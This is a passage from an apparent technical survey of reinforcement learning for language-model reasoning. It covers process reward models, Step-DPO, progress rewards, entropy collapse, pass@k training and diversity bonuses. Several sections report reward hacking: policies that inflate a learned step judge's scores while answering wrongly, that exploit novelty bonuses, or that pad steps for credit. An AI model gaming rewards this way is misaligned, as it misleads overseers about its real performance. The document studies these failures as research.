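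So the trained model had learned useful decisions, and its own pass@256 didn't fully reflect their value. Its responses were also less varied than the combination's, with an average of 3.2 different openings across 16 attempts at a problem, compared with 9.7. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the loss of variety caused the difference at k = 256. The results also don't prove that training created reasoning that the base model could never produce. The combination also runs both models at every token, so it uses more compute for the same number of attempts.

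### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code, with a few results on puzzles. Preference optimisation more often deals with advice, summaries and other responses that have no answer key, and scores them with a learned reward model.

Some of the mechanisms behind narrowing don't depend on the kind of reward, so we should expect some narrowing with learned reward models too, though the amount could be quite different. The policy still learns only from responses it samples, and the score still applies to the whole trace. Updates on common prompts can also make a rare approach less likely on other prompts.

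The argument about groups with no correct sample applies less well to learned rewards. A reward model usually gives eight poor responses eight different scores, so training can favour the least poor and improve the policy step by step. *Scaling Up RL* similarly rewarded code by the fraction of unit tests it passed. But the differences between a reward model's scores for poor responses may be mostly error. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that a reward model has to extrapolate further from its training data as the policy changes. A policy that seems to have moved beyond its base model may only have found responses that the reward model scores too highly.

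Pass@k is hard to apply without a reliable way to check responses. If a reward model's scores are used to choose the best of 256 responses, the choice will favour responses that are scored too highly, so the scores would exaggerate what the policy can do. The chat experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues and in *Thinking LLMs* measured the average quality of responses, which can rise whether the range of prompts the model can answer well grows or shrinks. A direct test would need people to judge many responses to each prompt from the model before and after training, and count the prompts with at least one acceptable response.

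## Scoring the steps of reasoning

An automatic check on the final answer can't detect flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right result, and it gives no signal when every attempt at a problem fails. Scoring the reasoning itself could help in both cases. A process reward is a score for the individual steps of a reasoning trace, or for the trace as a whole. It usually comes from a process reward model, a neural network trained to judge steps. A policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

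### Building a process reward model

People can label each step as correct or incorrect. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators read a model's solutions to school mathematics problems and mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that is wrong or that must be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and the mistake and all later steps incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels predicts, after each step, the probability that the steps so far are correct.

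Such close reading is slow and expensive. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, describe a cheaper method, Math-Shepherd, which judges a step by what can follow it:

1. Cut the solution off after the step.
2. Have a model finish it several times.
3. Check the final answers. The label can be the share of correct ones, or simply "correct" if any continuation succeeds.

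A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations at eight per step. The label measures whether that particular model can still solve the problem, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right.

Step scores can also be learned from labels on final answers alone, an idea that *BioPRM* (2026) credits to Yuan and colleagues (2024). In DPO, a policy's implied reward for a response is β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If a reward model of the same form is trained on final-answer labels, the part of the reward that comes from a step's tokens can serve as that step's score.

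Some methods need a single score for the whole solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies together each step's probability of being correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while 30 give 0.21, so a longer solution scores much lower even if its steps are just as good. Other methods use the lowest step score instead.

### Credit in a short solution

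Suppose Ana buys 4 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 15 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 friends, so each friend gets 11. The policy solves this problem half the time, but in one attempt it gets the subtraction wrong and answers 12. The success rates below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Credit from the final score | Human label | Success rate of continuations | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
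| 4 × 12 = 48 | −0.5 | Correct | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 48 − 15 = 35 | −0.5 | Incorrect | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.7, so 12 each | −0.5 | Incorrect | 0 | −0.20 |

The final score is 0 and the expected score is 0.5, so every step gets a credit of −0.5, including the correct multiplication. The human labels and the success rates both place the error at the subtraction. The changes in the last column add up to −0.5, the same as the credit from the final score, because every success rate except the first and last is added once and subtracted once.

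Suppose the last step rounds down to 11 instead. The answer is right, so the final score gives every step a credit of +0.5. The changes in success rate become +0.10, −0.40 and +0.80, so the unjustified rounding gets the most credit. Only the human labels still mark the last two steps as wrong.

Labels based on continuations therefore share a weakness of the answer check. They are also noisy. If the true success rate after the faulty subtraction is 0.20, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and the more lenient rule would then label the step correct.

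### Preference pairs of single steps

A developer can use step scores without changing the policy, by sampling many solutions and picking the one with the best scores. In reinforcement learning, each step's tokens can receive credit for the scores of that step and later ones. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there, then fine-tuned the policy on the resulting solutions.

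Preference optimisation can also work on single steps. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Step-DPO*. Both sides of a preference pair start with the same prompt x and the same correct steps s₁ to s₍ₖ₋₁₎, and they differ only in the next step. The loss is −log σ(βh), as in DPO, with

h = log[ π(s_w | x, s₁…s₍ₖ₋₁₎) / π_ref(s_w | x, s₁…s₍ₖ₋₁₎) ] − log[ π(s_l | x, s₁…s₍ₖ₋₁₎) / π_ref(s_l | x, s₁…s₍ₖ₋₁₎) ]

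For Ana's pens, the correct step s_w would be "48 − 15 = 33" and the incorrect step s_l would be "48 − 15 = 35". Ordinary DPO on two complete solutions would also adjust the probabilities of the opening steps and the steps after the mistake.

To build the preference pairs, the researchers collected wrong solutions and located the first mistake in each, with help from GPT-4 or a person. The model then tried again from that point, and the researchers paired the mistaken step with a new one that led to the correct answer. Training on about 10,000 pairs raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 3 points for models with over 70 billion parameters. The model's own corrections worked better than corrections by people or GPT-4, which fits the evidence in favour of on-policy data. But a preferred step only has to lead to the right answer, so some preferred steps may be unsound.

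A process reward model can also supply the preference pairs. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses one this way for models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The reward model scores each step on whether it is logical and whether the documents support it. *PRO-Step* uses these scores to guide a search through possible next steps, then builds preference pairs from that search.

### Early comparisons

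Uesato and colleagues compared step labels with answer labels on GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one reward model on people's step labels and another on labels that marked every step of a solution by whether its final answer was correct. The last column below shows how often a correct answer came from reasoning with at least one mistake.

| Policy | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind correct answers |
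|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with the answer-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
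| Fine-tuned, then trained with the step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first policy learned from correct answers, and the only human reasoning it saw was the five worked examples in its prompt. It answered almost as well as the policy trained on human solutions, but its reasoning was flawed much more often. Using a reward model improved the results greatly, whichever labels it was trained on. The differences between the two reward models are too small to matter, given how much the annotators disagreed.

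The reward model trained on answer labels gave scores that agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the answer labels themselves. This may be because checking the steps is the easiest way to predict whether a school arithmetic solution will reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to the dataset.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that step labels had a clearer advantage on harder problems. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 of these labels and trained a process reward model built on GPT-4. Choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, it picked a correct solution to 78.2% of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. The team didn't train the policy on these scores, so the experiment shows only that step labels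 help to select good solutions. They may be less reliable as a training signal, because a policy in training can change its writing to suit the reward model.

### Rewarding progress

The success rate after a step is a poor measure of how much the step helped. If the policy has a 0.60 chance of success and restates the question, that step scores 0.60 despite achieving nothing. On a hard problem, a useful idea might raise the chance from 0.02 to 0.06, yet it would score a tenth as much as the restatement.

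Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's reward should be the change in the chance of success. The restatement then earns 0 and the useful idea earns 0.04. They measure this change for a separate model, called the prover, and add it to the ordinary outcome signal. The credit for a step is

(policy's chance of success after the step) + α × (change in the prover's chance of success)

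where α sets the weight of the progress reward.

If the prover is the policy itself, the extra term only makes updates larger, because outcome training already favours steps in proportion to how much they improve the policy's chance of success. A different prover can add information. For example, it could make eight attempts and count as successful if any is correct. The useful idea then raises the prover's chance of success from 0.15 to 0.39, a change of 0.24 instead of 0.04. A prover that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails would be a poor choice, because good and bad steps would barely affect its chance of success.

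Rewarding progress can aid exploration because training can reinforce a promising step even if every attempt in a group ends in a wrong answer, when GRPO would provide no training signal. But progress is estimated from whether continuations succeed, so if none succeeds from any point, the measured progress is zero everywhere.

Each step must also receive credit only for its own progress. If training also credited a step with the progress of all later steps, the intermediate success rates would cancel, as in the example of Ana's pens, leaving little more than the final score.

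Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict progress and used the predictions as rewards in online reinforcement learning. Compared with outcome reward models, this method needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

### Whether the final score makes learning harder

A combination lock with ten dials illustrates when step scores should matter. Suppose that after each try the lock displays how many digits are right, but not which ones. Random tries with the correct digit on a given dial score about 1 higher on average than tries without it, so a few hundred are enough to work out the combination. The total is therefore almost as useful as a separate score for each dial.

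Now suppose the only feedback is whether the lock opens. There are 10 billion combinations, and almost every try gives the same result. If each dial clicked at the right digit, 100 tries would be enough.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a general result similar to the one in the first lock example. If the final score is the sum of the step rewards and the training data cover the steps a good policy would take, learning from the final score needs more data than learning from the step rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. They also prove that the change in any policy's chance of success at each step can serve as an ideal process reward, for the same reason that the changes in the pens example add up to the credit from the final score.

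The coverage condition is hard for language models to meet. A step's context is all the text before it, so covering the last step of a good solution means covering nearly the whole solution. If the starting model almost never writes a good solution, the theorem guarantees little, as with the second lock.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an online algorithm that learns from final scores. The number of samples it needs grows with the problem's coverability, which also appears in XPO's guarantee. The paper also constructs problems where learning from final scores takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards. These problems rule out a general guarantee, but mathematics and writing may not be this hard.

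The two papers' results hold under different conditions, so they don't contradict each other. Both papers also compare final scores with accurate step rewards, but developers often use step scores from a model that makes mistakes.

### Whether step scores widen or narrow the search

Accurate step scores could help a policy find a much wider range of solutions. In the earlier example of a problem that needs five unusual decisions, the policy would need millions of attempts to produce a complete solution by chance. If a judge gave each useful decision a high score when it appeared, the policy could learn them one at a time, with about 20 attempts for each. But the judge has to score useful decisions highly even when they are unusual, and developers often label steps in ways that favour familiar ones.

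*VersaPRM* (2025) instructs the labeller to mark a step "BAD" if checking it would take extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or obscure references. A correct but unfamiliar step could therefore be marked "BAD". The instructions also accept a sensible step that turns out to lead in the wrong direction, so they don't discourage every kind of exploration.

When labels come from continuations, a step scores higher if the labelling model is more likely to complete the solution correctly from it. Suppose a substitution would let an expert solve a problem in two lines, but the model completes the solution correctly from there only 5% of the time. A routine expansion from which the model succeeds 40% of the time would get a much higher score.

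Labels that stop at the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues' do, contain no judgements on how a solution recovers. This is a problem because current reasoning models often detect an error and go back, and a reward model trained on such labels may score everything after the error as worthless.

Gan and colleagues address this with two probabilities for each step: a, the chance that it breaks valid reasoning, and c, the chance that it repairs invalid reasoning. The probability p that the reasoning is currently valid then changes as follows:

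new p = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)c

If p starts at 1 and a faulty step has a = 0.9, p falls to 0.10. If the next step corrects the fault, with c = 0.8 and a = 0.02, p recovers to 0.82. Training with these scores improved results by an average of 2.1% over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used process reward model.

Process reward models are also least reliable on difficult problems, where exploration matters most. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than a language model prompted to criticise each step.

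Researchers would need to compare pass@k with and without step scores to find out which effect is stronger. The 2026 reward comparisons described below instead measure accuracy with one attempt or average response quality.

### Exploiting the step scores

DeepSeek-AI (2025) tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 and decided against them for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, a process reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without doing the task better, and retraining the reward model complicates the process. DeepSeek-AI still found process reward models useful for ranking finished responses, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale training.

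*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that using a learned step judge lets models exploit the reward in ways that automatic answer checks had prevented. The paper proposes checking each step with a program instead, which is harder to fool but works only when the reasoning has a form that a program can check.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the exploitation and tried to limit it. VeriGate adds step scores to GRPO only when the answer check gives no signal:

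1. Sample a group of solutions and check their answers.
2. If some are correct and others wrong, use ordinary GRPO and ignore the step scores.
3. If all are wrong, add up the process reward model's scores from each step to the end of the solution.
4. Subtract the group's average from each sum and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the credit for that step's tokens.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with this and several other rewards. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests, calculated from their results.

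| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, standard GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer check, a corrected version called Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Using step scores as the only reward severely reduced this model's accuracy, although a 7-billion-parameter model lost only about one point. The scores helped when they were used only for groups with no correct answer. VeriGate's reported gains of "about 20%" and 12% for the two models are averages of relative gains; accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one test, AMC, and Dr. GRPO achieved over half of the smaller model's gain without step scores.

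The exploitation was clearest on problems that standard GRPO had failed to solve. When the reward was the product of the step scores, those scores rose rapidly while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one example, the policy wrote a tidy, numbered solution with plausible steps and a wrong answer.

Agrawal and colleagues then had a second process reward model, which had played no part in training, score the responses.

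| | Score from the training judge | Score from the second judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first policy had clearly learned to get high scores from one judge. The researchers conclude that VeriGate improved reasoning, but both policies answered less than 2% of questions correctly, so that conclusion depends on trusting the second judge.

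VeriGate's credit provably doesn't change if every summed score for a problem rises by the same amount, so a policy can't gain credit by raising them all equally. However, it could still benefit from adding steps. If all steps score 0.5, the first step of an eight-step solution has a sum of 4, while the first step of a four-step solution has a sum of 2. When these are the only two solutions in the group, the first steps receive credits of about +1.9 and +0.1, although every step is equally good.

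### Checking steps against a reference

Exact checks avoid the errors of a learned judge. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with five mixtures of process and outcome reward. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. The last two columns of the table below come from a sample of 45 questions.

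| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid traces | Average difference in length from the reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 10% process | 49.3% | not given | not given |
| 50% process | 57.4% | not given | not given |
| 90% process | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

Process reward alone gave the highest accuracy, but its traces were the least valid and the furthest from the reference length. These results contradict the abstract, which describes the reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length. Adding a 10% weight for the final answer seems to have made the reasoning much more coherent with little loss of accuracy.

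These are single training runs, and the rewards differed in more than where they were applied. The process reward used the full reference solutions, which contain more information than the answers. It also gave no credit for valid steps that weren't in the reference, so it could discourage other methods.

A small process reward helped in a different setting. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a model with 107 million parameters on invented stories about people who own, lend and break things. Some tasks asked it to work backwards and infer a missing event. If the answer was right, the reward was

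λ × (1 if the whole trace matches the reference, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ)

and if the answer was wrong, the reward was zero.

With λ = 0, training made the model worse at these backward tasks. Setting λ to 0.2 removed this decline in both data mixtures tested. But a solution counted as correct only if its trace also matched the reference, so under pure outcome reward the model may have kept finding right answers while its traces drifted from the required form.

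With this reward, a sound derivation earns λ more than a lucky guess, so the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the derivation's odds relative to the guess by exp(λ/β). If the reference model guesses 20 times for every proper derivation, at β = 0.25 a weight of λ = 0.2 reduces the ratio to 9 to 1, and a weight of 0.8 makes derivations slightly more common than guesses. The reward still gives no signal when every answer is wrong, so it helps the policy choose among routes to a correct answer but not find one in the first place.

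### Scoring reasoning on open-ended tasks

Requests for advice or a summary have no reference reasoning, and judging a model's reasoning step by step makes little sense for them. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead score the whole trace against a checklist written for each prompt. They call this the Thinking Checklist Reward (TCR).

1. Before training, GPT-4o reads a preference pair and lists the considerations that make the better response better, such as the user's intent or a constraint in the request.
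2. During training, a reward model scores the policy's response.
3. A language model scores the trace on each checklist item, from 2 to 10.
4. Average scores above 6 count as a bonus, after subtracting the part that the response's score would predict.

The formula for the bonus is

max( 0, checklist score − m × response score )

after rescaling both scores. Here m is a running average of the ratio between them. If the checklist score is 0.5, the response score is 0.5 and m is 0.6, the bonus is 0.2. Liu and colleagues give it a weight of 0.05, so it adds only 0.01 to the reward. Such a small amount matters mainly when several responses to a prompt have nearly equal scores.

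The subtraction is there because good traces and good responses tend to go together. In tests on Qwen3 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.50. One score therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so the trace may provide extra information. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, though, and some of the correlation may arise because GPT-4o gave both scores.

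Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with and without TCR. GPT-4.1 compared their responses on three sets of prompts, and the models trained with TCR won 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points more often than they lost. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected gains were under 2 points, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly improved. Without the subtraction, the method did worse for all five models.

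In a test on one of the models, prompt-specific checklists also worked better than a single checklist for all prompts or a general score for the trace. This may explain why RLMT had worse results when an ordinary reward model read the trace. But the checklists also bring in GPT-4o's knowledge of what matters in each prompt, which the model trained without TCR did not get. A fairer comparison would give the same checklists to a judge that reads only the response.

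## Rewarding variety in reasoning

Process rewards depend on a judge that can tell good reasoning from bad. A developer can also encourage exploration without judging the steps, by rewarding attempts that differ from one another in wording, final answer or method. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, for example, a model could pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, or add them one at a time. Both methods give the same answer, and the model can word each in many ways.

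### Why one correct solution crowds out another

In theory, the ideal policy keeps the original odds between two equally good solutions, but ordinary training tends to change them. Suppose a policy reaches the right answer by solution A 30% of the time and by solution B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. In the simple policy described earlier, with one adjustable score per option, A and B both have an advantage of 0.6, meaning their reward is 0.6 above average. But A is three times as likely, so its score rises three times as fast.

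| | A | B | Wrong | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.90 |
| Ideal policy at 95% accuracy | 71% | 24% | 5% | 0.74 |
| Simple policy trained to 95% accuracy | 87% | 8% | 5% | 0.47 |

Training raises the odds of A over B from 3:1 to 11:1 and makes B rarer than before, even though B is always correct. A KL penalty would counteract this, but many developers set it to zero.

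Entropy, in the last column, measures how spread out a distribution is. For language models, researchers usually measure the spread of the next-token distribution:

H = average of −log π(y_t | x, y_<t) over the tokens the policy samples

H is zero if the policy always puts all its probability on one next token, and 0.69 if it always splits the probability equally between two. Even the ideal policy loses some entropy as it stops giving wrong answers, so a fall in entropy doesn't by itself mean that the policy has lost useful variety.

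The loss of variety can also spread between problems. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared all the samples drawn during GRPO training with an equal number from the starting model. The model in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the starting model. It also produced fewer distinct answers on questions it had not yet solved, even though those questions gave no reward. The researchers conclude that when a model concentrates its answers on questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions also become less varied.

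### Entropy and performance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters as they trained on mathematics and code. In runs of 2,400 updates without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, the first 200 updates brought 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. A simple curve fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

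R = b − a · exp(H)

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 37% at 0.5 nats and 48% at 0.1 nats, and it can't exceed 50%, because entropy can't fall below zero. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

The fit doesn't show that low entropy stops progress. Accuracy and entropy both change steadily during training, so a curve could link them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training data have shown different patterns. They also found no relationship between the level of entropy and performance when they deliberately raised entropy.

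Low entropy may do harm beyond limiting exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapses more severely are also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

### Keeping entropy up

The simplest remedy is to subtract αH from the loss, where α sets the size of the bonus. It takes almost no extra compute, but the right α is hard to find. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy rise uncontrollably. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that the same value could make their model collapse.

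An entropy bonus also rewards uncertainty about wording as much as uncertainty about method. Suppose a trace has 50 places where the policy chooses evenly between two synonyms and one where it chooses evenly between two methods. The synonym choices contribute about 35 nats of entropy and the method choice contributes 0.69, so the policy can get nearly the whole bonus by varying its wording.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage and treats that term as a constant when computing the update. Tokens chosen where the policy is uncertain get extra credit, but the update doesn't directly push the policy to be less certain. In the paper's experiments, self-checks, rare solutions and words that connect steps tended to appear where entropy was high.

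Another approach changes the limit on each update. When a token has a positive advantage, PPO and GRPO usually stop raising its probability once it has grown by a factor of 1.2 since sampling. A token that starts at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Asymmetric clipping, or "clip-higher", raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so the probability of rare tokens can rise slightly further.

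Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens that lower entropy most, which are both likely and highly rewarded. They score each token by

(its log-probability − the average) × (its advantage − the average)

Clip-Cov randomly chooses 0.02% of all tokens, only from those with high scores, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the highest-scoring tokens. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

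| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Clip-higher helped early in training but later became unstable, and it lowered the larger model's MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2. KL-Cov's gains are substantial for the larger model, but these are all pass@1 scores, so they don't show whether the model could solve more problems given hundreds of attempts, or whether it used more varied methods.

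### Rewarding a group for one success

Pass@k training, the method of Chen and colleagues, gives a group of k attempts a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

∇[ 1 − (1 − p)^k ] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

Ordinary training follows ∇p, so the new reward multiplies each problem's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8:

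| Success rate p | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 6.9 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |

Hard problems gain weight and easy ones almost drop out. A problem with no correct sample still gives no signal.

For a single problem, the multiplier changes the size of the update but not its direction. In the example with solutions A and B, the policy would still reach odds of 11 to 1 by the time it was 95% accurate, though it would take much longer. Pass@k training therefore preserves variety partly by training less on problems the model can already solve.

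It can also favour variety when the model can't tell which method a problem needs. Suppose two problems look alike to the model, but one needs method A and the other method B. Always using A solves one of them, and choosing at random solves each half the time, so average pass@1 is 50% either way. With eight attempts, always using A still gives 50%, while choosing at random gives 99.6%.

In practice, Chen and colleagues calculate the credit from every possible group of k among N samples. If c samples are correct and w are wrong, the share of groups with a success is G = 1 − C(w, k)/C(N, k). Their formulas simplify to

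√( (1 − G)/G ) for each correct sample and −(c/w) · √( (1 − G)/G ) for each wrong one

This takes no more sampling than ordinary training. The researchers report that a problem receives the most total credit at 25% accuracy, compared with 50% in ordinary training. With 32 samples, their formulas put this peak at 25% for k = 4 and 12.5% for k = 8. If 25 of the 32 samples are correct, every group of eight contains a correct one, and the problem has no further effect on training.

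The table shows pass@1 and pass@k for three models. The Qwen models trained on text puzzles, and the Seed model answered questions about images.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
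| Seed1.5-VL-Small | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

For the smallest model, pass@k training improved both pass@k and pass@1. For the other two, it raised pass@k by 1.4 and 1.1 points over ordinary training but lowered pass@1 by 0.7, although the paper says the method does not harm pass@1. Pass@k training followed by ordinary training gave the best scores for all three models. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, and much of the smallest model's gain came from one type of puzzle, on which pass@1 rose from 14.0 to 96.9.

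Larger values of k slowed learning, though a higher learning rate made up for this. Chen and colleagues assessed variety by counting distinct answers among wrong attempts at mazes and by measuring entropy. Both were higher than with ordinary training, but neither shows that the model used different methods.

### Bonuses for rare answers

Song and colleagues reward variety in final answers directly. Their first bonus comes from the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, a standard form of optimism:

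bonus = min( 1, 1/√N(x, a) )

where N(x, a) is the number of times training has sampled answer a to question x. An answer earns 1 the first time, 0.5 by the fourth and 0.1 by the hundredth. The update changes the probability of the trace but not of the answer tokens, so the policy can't earn the bonus merely by writing a different number after the same reasoning.

This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve its test scores. The researchers suspect that it kept drawing the policy back to answers already known to be wrong. A later version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus and, when that constant is 0.5, penalises answers seen more than four times. The penalty would also discourage correct answers, so the researchers switch the bonus off when every sample for a question is correct.

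Another method, Batch, uses only the current samples. It penalises each sample by the number of other samples with the same answer, divided by the total number of samples. If five of eight samples have the answer 12, two have 11 and one has 9, the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.

The team tested UCB-Con and Batch on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, with three runs of each and four mathematics tests. Both generally improved on GRPO at pass@1 and at pass@k up to k = 32, the largest value tested. UCB-Con lowered Qwen's pass@1 early in training, and in some settings its final pass@8 to pass@32 was no better than GRPO's. Batch did better at large k by the end of training. Batch averaged 5.4 distinct answers among eight samples for an unsolved question, compared with 4.9 for UCB-Con and 4.8 for GRPO.

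A policy can exploit both bonuses. It can earn the UCB bonus by giving the same rare answer in every sample, and it can avoid the Batch penalty by repeating the same eight distinct wrong answers in every round. If a question has one correct answer, more variety in answers also means more wrong answers. Neither bonus rewards using different methods to reach the same correct answer.

Counting answers is practical only when there are few distinct ones. The starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, but counting is impractical for essays or proofs because two are almost never identical.

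### Bonuses for internal novelty

A model's internal activations can provide a measure of novelty when counting isn't possible. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, describe such a bonus, RepExp:

1. Sample a group of attempts at a problem.
2. For each attempt, average the model's last-layer activations over all its tokens and compress the result into a vector h of 512 numbers.
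3. Add up the group's vectors in the matrix Σ = λI + sum of h hᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant.
4. Add β · hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h to the attempt's reward for correctness.

The bonus is large if h points in a direction that few other attempts share. Suppose λ = 1 and eight attempts each have a vector h of length 1. If seven of the vectors are identical and the eighth is at right angles to them, each of the seven attempts gets a bonus of β/8 and the eighth gets β/2.

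When every attempt in a group fails, the group now gives a signal, but only about novelty. If training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does, the size of β hardly matters in such a group. The unusual attempt gets a credit of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, even if β is tiny and the unusual attempt is nonsense.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024. When allowed many attempts per problem (large k), GRPO fell below the starting model, while RepExp matched or exceeded it. On AIME, RepExp solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as GRPO did with 256. RepExp did slightly worse at small k. A GRPO variant that gives improbable responses more reward was slightly ahead of RepExp on AIME up to k = 64.

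A bonus for variety can recover only what ordinary training loses, which was just half a point at pass@256 in the 2026 experiments by Cai and colleagues. To gain much more than that, the bonus would have to help models solve new problems as well as preserve their existing range.

RepExp's responses were also less probable under the starting model. The researchers take this as a sign of novel behaviour, but rewording alone could make a response less probable.

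The bonus depends on the quality of the model's internal representations. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to pick the most varied responses from a large pool and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. Selecting responses this way helped strong models most and sometimes hurt weak ones, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It also stopped helping when they sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and they suspect this was because incoherent text looked novel.

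### Rewarding differences in meaning

DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, asks a trained classifier whether two responses mean the same thing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, define the reward as

quality × share of the other responses that differ in meaning

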